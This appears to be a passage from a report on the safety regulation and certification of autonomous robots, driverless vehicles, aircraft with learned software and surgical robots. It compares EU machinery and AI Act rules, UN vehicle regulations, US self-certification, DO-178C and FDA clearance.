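Under the new requirements, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is easy to check for a robot that carries listed parts along listed routes. For a robot that uses a foundation model to fetch whatever a worker asks for, the movement space can still be defined as an aisle, but the task is much harder to define. If the maker defined it as "bring any object under 5 kg from these shelves", the robot would be within its task even when it brought a solvent that gives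 off toxic fumes.

Makers must also enable a record of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, data on safety decisions must remain available for one year. Where necessary, authorities can demand the source code or programming logic. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which doesn't describe a neural network's weights. An inspector might therefore receive the code that performs a person detector's multiplications but be unable to tell from it why the detector missed someone.

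Existing standards are not yet fully aligned with the new regulation. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were comparing about 670 of them with it. The Commission plans to carry standards over with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A question-and-answer document from the European standards body CEN, *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), warns that the 2027 date is fixed. If the Commission has no list of standards by then, there will be no presumption of conformity.

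A new edition of a standard can also diverge from the law. At the 2026 meeting, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, conflicted with the regulation's rules on physical guards. The participants agreed the draft needed improvement.

### Who is responsible for the finished robot

An industrial arm without a gripper can't do any specific job, so it generally counts as partly completed machinery. Its maker must meet the requirements relevant to the arm, supply assembly instructions and sign a declaration of incorporation. The integrator that combines the arm with a gripper, a mobile base and a scanner becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine, so it must assess the whole machine's risks and attach the CE mark. A warehouse owner who builds a robot for their own use has the same duties.

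ISO 10218 has a similar division, with the first part covering the robot and the second covering applications and robot cells. A voluntary certificate to the first part shows that a certification body found the arm compliant, but it doesn't cover the gripper, the load or the aisle. For example, an arm that stays within the contact limits when empty may exceed them at the same speed when it carries a heavy part. If it does and the integrator doesn't lower the speed, the application is unsafe even though the arm's certificate is still valid.

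The certificate doesn't replace the declaration of conformity. It can save the integrator from repeating tests on the arm, but it supports the presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal lists the edition of the standard that the certification body used.

General-purpose humanoids don't fit well into the division between complete and partly completed machines. The regulation treats a machine as complete if it lacks only the software for a specific application that its maker foresaw. A humanoid sold to move boxes is therefore complete even if the buyer downloads the box-moving program later. A maker who sells the same humanoid as a platform for any application could argue that it is only partly completed. The buyer would then have the manufacturer's duties without being able to examine the balance controller, on which much of the robot's safety depends.

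The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a humanoid sold for research is unlikely to qualify if its maker also expects factories to use it in production. The regulation also exempts household appliances for domestic use, as far as EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It seems unsettled whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance.

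### When a notified body has to examine it

The regulation's Annex I lists the categories with special assessment rules. Part A has six, and a notified body must always take part in their assessment. Two of them concern learning:

- Safety components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety component here is a device or program that a company sells separately.
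- Machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately, "in respect only of those systems".

Part B has 19 categories, including circular saws, presses and devices that detect people. Makers of these products may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

The maker can choose whether the notified body examines the design and a specimen, approves and monitors the maker's quality system, or examines each machine individually. A certificate from a design examination is valid for at most five years.

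The notified body assesses only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). If the warehouse robot had a built-in learned person detector for its protective stop, the body would examine the detector but not the gripper, the brakes or the blind corner. The body's number would still appear after the CE mark, which could lead buyers to think it had approved the whole robot.

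A foundation model that only selects jobs and routes doesn't belong in either category, because it doesn't perform a safety function. A manufacturer can therefore sell the least predictable part of the robot without outside examination, provided a conventional scanner and brakes protect people. This is reasonable for collisions, for the same reasons that engineers can concentrate on verifying a monitor. The scanner and brakes offer much less protection against the toxic fumes, which no scanner would prevent.

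### Does a frozen network evolve?

Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats the inclusion of robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as central to the regulation. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold, as most networks in safety systems probably would.

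On the narrow reading, only systems that continue to learn in operation count as self-evolving. One of the questioners in CEN's document took this view. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning". Other passages in the regulation fit this reading. For instance, makers must assess hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network has no such evolution.

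The reply to the questioner, apparently from Peter Broertjes, a machinery official at the Commission, proposed that a system should instead be considered self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react and a safety function is involved. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) reaches a similar result by arguing that the evolution takes place during training and affects later operation. It focuses on a system's capacity to adapt rather than when it learns, and includes pre-trained networks and systems trained by reinforcement learning, even if their makers freeze them. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, while makers benefit from a narrow one.

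The purpose of Part A gives the broad reading some support. The Commission may add a category with serious potential risk to Part A because harmonised standards are lacking or risk assessment methods are uncertain. Both reasons apply almost as much to a frozen person detector as to one that continues to learn.

The predictability test is hard to apply. A frozen network's outputs are repeatable, but engineers can't predict how a large one will respond to images they haven't tried. A verifier can prove the top speed that a network with two neurons can command, so that network would presumably pass the test, while a camera network with millions of weights would fail. The regulation doesn't mention predictability, though it would be a sensible place to draw the line. When another participant asked for a definition, they were told that national market surveillance authorities would decide, and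 ultimately the EU's Court of Justice.

The practical effect depends on how the maker sells the detector.

| Detector with a frozen network | If frozen networks count | If they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | A notified body examines it | A notified body examines it unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the robot and never sold separately | A notified body examines the detector | The maker assesses the robot alone |

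For now, the dispute makes little difference to detectors sold separately, because devices that detect people are in Part B and existing standards don't fully cover AI. It matters a great deal for built-in detectors, because on the narrow reading a robot maker could avoid outside examination by building its own detector instead of buying one that a notified body had examined. That would be strange, since a company that specialises in detectors probably has more experience with them.

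The Commission is preparing a guide, which won't be legally binding, that should help with applying the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which is drafting it, set 12 January 2026 as the date for first texts on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, experts approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. As of 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation applies, the editorial group had not fully agreed on the AI text. The complete guide was due by the end of the year.

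The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, while the broad reading seems to fit the purpose better. Until a court decides, a maker whose robot has a built-in learned detector would be prudent to use a notified body. If an authority later concluded that frozen networks count, a maker who had assessed the robot without a notified body would have used the wrong procedure and might have to withdraw the robot.

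### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI safety components in products that need third-party assessment for health or safety reasons. A machine-learning system that detects people could therefore have come under both the AI Act and machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

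The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, so the requirements have to come through each product's own law. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

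Industry argues that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The benefit is probably smaller than it sounds, because the notified bodies' earlier guidance already allowed a machinery body to check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body for AI. The change mainly spares manufacturers a second set of legal requirements and the related paperwork.

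Until the delegated acts apply, makers can sell robots with learned safety components under the general machinery requirements alone. Critics can point to this gap, which lasts about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. Part of it would exist even if machinery were in Section A, because the same omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk products from August 2027 to August 2028. The general requirements are also demanding, since errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, whether or not the system is learned. But they don't specify how a maker should collect training images or report serious incidents with AI.

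A more serious weakness is that the law has no fallback if the Commission misses its deadline. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to machinery automatically in August 2028, but under Section B, machinery would be left without them if the delegated act were late or blocked. Makers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own, but preparation of those standards has been delayed, according to the omnibus.

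Some duties may disappear. The AI Act requires employers who use high-risk AI to assign people to oversee it and to inform workers about it. The article that sets these duties is not among those that still apply to machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Other EU laws protect workers who use machines, but they were not written for learned detectors. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise obligations, not eliminate them, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

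The dispute over frozen networks also affects how the AI Act applies. The Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into the warehouse robot doesn't need that assessment, the new AI requirements may not apply to it even after 2028.

### Robots among the public and robots that balance

ISO 13482, from 2014, is the main international safety standard for robots that help people outside factories. It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, toys, flying robots and robots faster than 20 km/h. A robot that cleans a pedestrian underpass doesn't clearly belong to any of the three types, although it works among the public. The draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general, which should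 close much of this gap.

The standards that apply to a robot can depend on where it is used. An arm that hands parts to trained workers is an industrial robot, but the same arm serving coffee in a station is a service robot. The maker has to repeat the risk assessment for the station because the customers may include children.

Humanoids have no safe state with the power off. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so a stop that cuts the power and drops the robot on someone would violate it. The regulation also allows an operational stop in which the motors keep their power, provided the control system monitors and maintains the standstill. This is close to what a humanoid needs, but its maker still has to show that the robot will stay upright.

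Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over during use, which no maker of walking robots can guarantee. Where the state of the art makes an aim impossible to achieve, the regulation requires a design that comes as close to it as possible. Humanoids can therefore be legal, but it is unclear how stable they must be.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that need active balance, whether they walk or roll. In 2025 it was a working draft that national standards bodies had yet to vote on, and publication is planned for 2028. Until then, makers have no dedicated standard to support a presumption of conformity for the robot's balance. They can still declare conformity themselves, because humanoids are not in Annex I. A humanoid with a conventional safety system therefore needs less outside examination than a hand-fed circular saw whose maker doesn't fully follow the harmonised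 standards.

The Commission could add humanoids to Part A, and the lack of harmonised standards would be one reason to do so. But it also has to consider at least four years of accident data, and few humanoids have worked in factories that long. Its current accident study may not help much. According to the minutes of the 2026 meeting, national data are inconsistent, and the study covers only accidents at work because the European database of other injuries was incompatible. The study would therefore omit accidents with service robots in homes or shops.

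### The United States and China

In the United States, companies generally do not need federal approval to sell an industrial robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than robot makers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. It can also use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

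ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the American standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition adopts the new ISO 10218. A companion standard, R15.08, covers mobile robots, including those with an arm, such as the warehouse robot. Both standards are voluntary, but OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, so an employer who ignores them takes a legal risk.

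Suppose the warehouse robot goes into service with its scanner set to 1.0 m. In the EU, its maker should have found the error before signing the declaration, and an authority can order a correction or a recall. In the United States, OSHA might discover the error only when it inspects the warehouse, perhaps after an injury. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550. The maker would have more to fear from a lawsuit by the injured worker, so it has a financial reason to test the robot but no prescribed procedure to follow.

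In practice, the difference may be smaller than these rules suggest. Most EU robots also reach the market without an outside examination, and a careless maker can sign a false declaration. The EU's advantage is that the maker has to prepare the evidence in advance, so after an accident an investigator should find a written risk assessment to compare with what happened.

In 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. The system has six groups: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. It is a plan for developing standards rather than a procedure for approving robots. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory from recommended standards, so the plan's effect on safety will depend on which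 safety standards the government makes mandatory. Much of the plan seems intended to make parts compatible and help the industry grow.

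## Approval of driverless vehicles, aircraft and medical robots

Most robot makers in the European Union can declare their own products safe. Makers of airliners can't do this anywhere, carmakers can in the United States but not in Europe, and makers of surgical robots usually need a decision from a public agency or a notified body. Road authorities have traditionally tested the finished vehicle, aviation authorities also examine how engineers developed the aircraft, and medical regulators often ask how a device compares with one already on sale. All three approaches developed around a trained driver, pilot or surgeon who could correct the machine's mistakes.

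### The global rules of 2026 for driverless vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a new car model needs type approval. The maker submits a representative vehicle to a national authority, whose experts test it against rules on features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. If it passes, the maker may sell any number of identical cars. Under a 1958 agreement run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), member countries accept one another's approvals. Testing a representative vehicle works for brakes, because a few measured stops predict later ones fairly well, but it is much less suitable for an automated driver, since no short list of test situations represents everything that happens on a road.

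On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for systems that do all the driving. The forum held two votes on identical rules, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, under which countries do not have to accept each other's approvals. The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

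WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what a manufacturer has to provide:

- an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system
- a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, with strict criteria for the credibility of the simulations
- a recorder for safety-relevant data
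- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

The demonstration is a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules use this approach instead of setting a single performance figure. Their nearest equivalent to a pass mark is a requirement that the system drive at least as safely as a competent human driver.

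That benchmark needs a number before anyone can apply it. In the areas where Waymo operates, average human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose competent drivers have half as many, or 1.9. A fleet with 2.5 would have about a third fewer injury crashes than the average driver but would still fail. It would pass if the maker's safety case used the average as its benchmark. A draft document to help authorities interpret the rules was due for discussion in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance matters because, under mutual recognition, a lenient reading by one authority would allow cars onto the roads of every country that applies the regulation.

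*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, also describes a distinction between systems that may ask a person in the car to take over and systems that don't need anyone. If the person doesn't respond, or there isn't one, the car has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This term is more modest than "minimal risk condition", the state Cruise's taxi was trying to reach when it dragged a pedestrian, but the hazard is the same if the car misjudges where people are.

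The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to accommodate vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Reports differ on when the new rules take effect. WAM gives roughly a month after the vote, and AFP, in The Korea Herald, gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but cautioned that they are the beginning of a framework and don't definitively validate the technology.

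### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards specify tests for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and each maker declares that its cars would pass. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a model before sale. It buys cars and tests them, investigates defects, and can order a recall. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive, so a company can legally sell a driverless car that has the required equipment without first showing NHTSA how it behaves at an intersection.

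The standards cause more difficulty for a car without driver's controls, because many of them assume that someone sits behind a windscreen. A maker can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rule changes for cars without driver's controls, covering gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights. These would remove obstacles to driverless designs without adding a test of driving ability. The American vote for the UN rules doesn't by itself change American rules, because the 1998 agreement obliges a country that votes in favour to start its own rule-making process, but not to adopt the result. AUTOCRYPT points out that countries can apply the UN rules through self-certification.

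States control who may drive, and some require a permit for driverless operation. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles for the vehicles and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco crash. NHTSA could investigate the cars, but the state could take them off its roads the same day.

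Recalls work better for software than for metal parts because a company can correct a whole fleet remotely. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted its path. Waymo corrected the software and later filed a recall of 444 vehicles. The two crashes revealed an error present in every car of the fleet, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence about other drivers. But a recall usually comes only after something has gone wrong on a public road.

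Waymo achieved its low crash rates under self-certification, which is a fair point in the system's favor. Supporters can add that Europe had few driverless taxis to measure. But Waymo's record doesn't show that self-certification would stop a careless company before its first serious crash, and the system didn't stop the one behind the Tempe test car.

### Great Britain's split between vehicle and operator

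The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation for self-driving on top of ordinary type approval. A vehicle qualifies if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The standard for safety depends on a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. They must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers and for better road safety overall.

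The Act also makes an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a journey doesn't require anyone able to take control, a licensed operator must oversee it, for example by dealing with breakdowns. A person who sits at the controls while the system drives cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

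Most of this depends on secondary legislation. The government's June 2025 timetable would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Developers know which kinds of approval they need, but they won't know how much evidence is enough until the safety principles are final.

### Aircraft software and its objectives

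Aviation authorities become involved years before the first aircraft is delivered. A manufacturer agrees with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its European counterpart, EASA, on how it will show that the design meets the rules, and the authority reviews the evidence as the work proceeds. For software, the accepted method is DO-178C, written by an international committee and published in Europe as ED-12C. The software's level depends on how bad a failure could be, as determined by the aircraft's safety assessment.

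| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision both ways |
| C | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | 26 | None |
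| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the developers must achieve and document, for example that every piece of source code traces to a requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check many of these results.

The coverage rule for level A is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose the warehouse robot's program brakes if the scanner detects a person or someone presses the button, provided the robot is moving. Level B needs only one test in which the program brakes and one in which it doesn't. Both could use the scanner and miss that the program reads the button from the wrong input. Level A requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes four of the eight possible combinations:

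| Scanner detects a person | Button pressed | Robot moving | Program brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in the scanner, the second and third only in the button, and the first and fourth only in the movement. The third test would reveal the wrong input.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers use formal proofs to meet some of the objectives that otherwise require reviews or tests, provided the software's requirements can be written as formulas. Developers must justify every assumption in the model and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. If they prove something about the source code, they also need evidence that the compiled program behaves the same way. For the warehouse stop, a proof that the program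 commands the brakes at every distance below 2.4 m could replace tests at dozens of distances, but engineers would still have to run the compiled program on the real controller. Airbus had replaced some tests of small program units with proofs before the supplement appeared.

### Why learned components fit badly

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains the mismatch between DO-178C and machine learning from the point of view of three aerospace companies. DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements and on structural coverage, which reveal little about a trained network.

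Both checks are required only from level C upward. Level D software needs requirements and tests against them, but not a detailed trace to the code or structural coverage, so it is not surprising that the pioneering American case was a level D function. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA used an "issue paper", the FAA's procedure for questions its rules don't settle, to agree on what evidence would be sufficient: a description of the network and its operating conditions, the origin of the data and the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA made no allowance for the network being a small part of a larger system.

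This is a useful precedent, but about the easiest possible case. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, a bad recommendation mostly wastes fuel, and the older algorithm can supply correct answers for any number of test cases. A network that has to recognise a runway in fog has none of these advantages.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA works upwards from such applications, while EASA begins with general guidance. EASA's guidance is based on learning assurance, the process for data and training described earlier. At first, it accepts only networks trained offline on labelled data, and it excludes them from level A or B software and hardware. Both agencies want the network fixed before the aircraft enters service.

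EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act applies to aviation through the sector's own law, as it now does to machinery, so EASA has to translate the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation terms. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

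In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of its AI guidance, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and AI based on explicit symbols, and it extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The earlier issues dealt with AI that assists people or works under their oversight, so this is the first to cover the aircraft most like a driverless taxi. The guidance is exploratory and doesn't yet give manufacturers a settled way to get such an aircraft approved.

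The industry's own standard for machine learning, which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing since 2019, is late. Called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, it would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The committee's slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

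The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on what to require at levels A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries mainly that the document will come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that the document focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. It would like makers to state requirements for measurable properties of the network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside its intended conditions.

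The FAA's concern seems well founded, but it doesn't conflict with EASA's emphasis on learning assurance, because a manufacturer needs both measurements and a sound process behind them. Until the agencies agree, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for companies that would bear the cost of this duplication, but the problem is real. They warn that it could make learned functions too expensive to build, including some that would improve safety, such as detecting unforeseen obstacles.

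### Surgical robots and the earlier device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple instruments, class II includes most surgical robots, and class III includes implanted pacemakers. A class III device generally needs clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. For most class II devices, the maker instead applies for clearance, known as a 510(k), by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The product must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or make it less safe. If no suitable earlier device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to classify a new type. In the European Union, a notified body must examine surgical robots and all other devices above the lowest risk class.

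The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, was cleared for general keyhole surgery in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments inside the patient, while the machine filters out tremor and scales down each movement. It was reasonable to compare the robot with conventional keyhole instruments because the surgeon still makes every cut.

Comparing a new device with an earlier one avoids unnecessary trials when the two are alike, but small differences can accumulate. Suppose each new model leads to 5% more complications than the one before, an increase too small for bench tests or a small trial to detect. After ten new models, each compared only with its predecessor, the complication rate is 1.05¹⁰ times the original, or 63% higher. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that clearance doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, and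 recommended replacing the system. The FDA kept it and has since tightened parts of it.

Similarity can also mislead when the important difference is outside the part that engineers copied. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, was involved in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987, with doses hundreds of times too high (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*). An earlier model, the Therac-20, had related software with at least one of the same errors, but its separate hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. Nobody was hurt, so the software gained a good reputation. The designers of the Therac-25 left out the interlocks.

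IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, deals with this kind of error through the development process. It sorts software into three classes: A if a failure can't injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause death or serious injury. Developers must assume a 100% probability that the software will fail, then consider what protects the patient. An independent hardware limit on force could therefore move part of a surgical robot's software to a lower class. Classes B and C add requirements such as tests of individual units and, for class C, a detailed design of each unit. Like DO-178C, the standard assumes that people can write that design down.

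Incident reports give some idea of what goes wrong with surgical robots in practice. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 8,061 concerned device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, instruments sparked in 10.5%, and instruments moved unintentionally in 8.6%. In about one in ten cases, the team had to restart the robot, continue without it or postpone the operation.

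There were about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 robotic operations, and this rate stayed fairly constant over the years. It was more than twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. Harder operations, sicker patients and less practice with the robot could each explain part of the difference.

The reports can't show whether robotic surgery is safer than conventional surgery. They contain no comparison group, hospitals and manufacturers don't report every event, and many reports don't establish whether the robot caused the harm. They are better evidence of how the robots fail. Most of the failures listed above involve instruments and electrical parts. A surgeon at the console could often notice such a failure and stop, but a robot that cut tissue by itself would have to detect the failure itself.

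A 2024 review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared since 2015 placed 86% at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the surgeon controls everything. Only 8% reached the third level, where the robot can carry out part of a procedure under a surgeon's supervision. The FDA listed two of the 49 as using machine learning. Machine-learning functions go through the same regulatory routes as other software, and makers can get some later changes approved in advance.

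| System | Who approves | Before or after sale | Main evidence | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 185 | National authority, accepted by the other countries that apply it | Before, with monitoring afterwards | Safety case, audit, simulation, track and road tests | Same route, with the evidence in the safety case |
| Vehicles in the United States | Maker certifies equipment; some states issue driving permits | Federal action mostly after; permits before driverless use | Maker's own tests, then crash reports and defect investigations | No specific federal standard |
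| Vehicles in Great Britain | Government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | Evidence measured against safety principles still to be completed | Same route |
| Aircraft | FAA or EASA | Before | Safety assessment, development objectives, tests and some proofs | Case by case, at low levels, fixed before service |
| Surgical robots | FDA in the United States, notified body in the EU | Before, with incident reports afterwards | Comparison with an earlier device, bench tests, sometimes clinical data | Same routes as other software |

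### When the product is also the operator

Governments approve a car and license its driver separately, as they do with aircraft and pilots, and with medical devices and surgeons. The product's approval can therefore leave out much of what the operator is responsible for. For example, nobody tests whether a conventional car gives way to an ambulance, because that is the driver's job.

The division also explains why the altitude network could be level D. If an autopilot followed its recommendations with no pilot to question them, a wrong altitude could bring the aircraft into another's path. The assessment would then put the same network at a higher level, possibly one for which no accepted method exists, so removing the operator makes approval harder even if engineers change nothing else.

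A driving test like the one people take would provide very little direct evidence that a driverless vehicle is safe. A British candidate drives for about 40 minutes, which is 17 miles at 25 mph. Driving that far without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the candidate crashes less than once in about six miles. The test works for people because the examiner already knows how people learn. An adult who stops for one pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for another in a green one. The examiner would need evidence that a learned system generalises in the same way.

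Some of the new rules combine the two approvals. The UN regulation covers compliance with traffic rules as well as equipment, and the British Act gives a company the driver's legal responsibility. California's change is narrower. Police there could not issue a traffic ticket to a car without a driver, but from July 2026 they can send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. None of these measures specifies how engineers should show that the system makes good decisions.

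### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers and choosing a verification method for each. In their flying example, the reactions layer corresponds to an autopilot that holds a course, the rules layer to the rules of the air, and the principles layer to airmanship, the judgement a good pilot uses when the rules don't fit.

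| Layer | What it does | Example in the warehouse | Suitable verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Brake at 2 m/s² when the controller commands it | Simulation, physical tests, proofs about motion |
| Rules | Follows explicit instructions for normal situations | Stand still while anyone is within 2.4 m | Model checking, theorem proving |
| Principles | Decides what to do when rules conflict or don't fit | Don't block people's escape from a fire | Model checking of an explicit decision program, plus test scenarios |

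The new element is the separation of rules from principles. A robot that only follows rules will stay in front of a fire exit when people surround it, because a rule forbids it to move. If a principle ranks escape above standing still, the robot may move slowly out of the way. To verify this, the designers would write the ranking into a rational agent and model-check it, as with the charger beside the exit.

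Such an agent also lets assessors examine why the system acted as it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has misread a sign or because speeding is the best way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification has to distinguish these cases, even though the car's speed is the same in both.

Assessors use the human licence as a starting point for deciding what to verify. They can test physical skills in simulation, but they need to test knowledge of the rules in scenarios, because software could memorise every answer in a written exam without being able to apply any of them. They then list the knowledge that human candidates are assumed to have. Pilots' exams don't test whether a candidate would notice a missing wing or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, but both kinds of knowledge have to be designed into an autonomous aircraft. Finally,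 assessors examine the law, including when breaking a rule is justified, and identify what the designers of the controls assumed about hands, reaction times and human confusion.

Regulators would have to state both what the system must never do and how much work it must complete. Without the second requirement, an automated air traffic controller could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

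### Objections to the three layers

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards and traffic laws are written for people, full of words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", and that no tool can reliably turn them into formulas. In 2020 they judged that certifying large autonomous systems against such texts was out of reach. Language models have since made translation easier, but somebody still has to decide what "reasonable" means at a particular junction.

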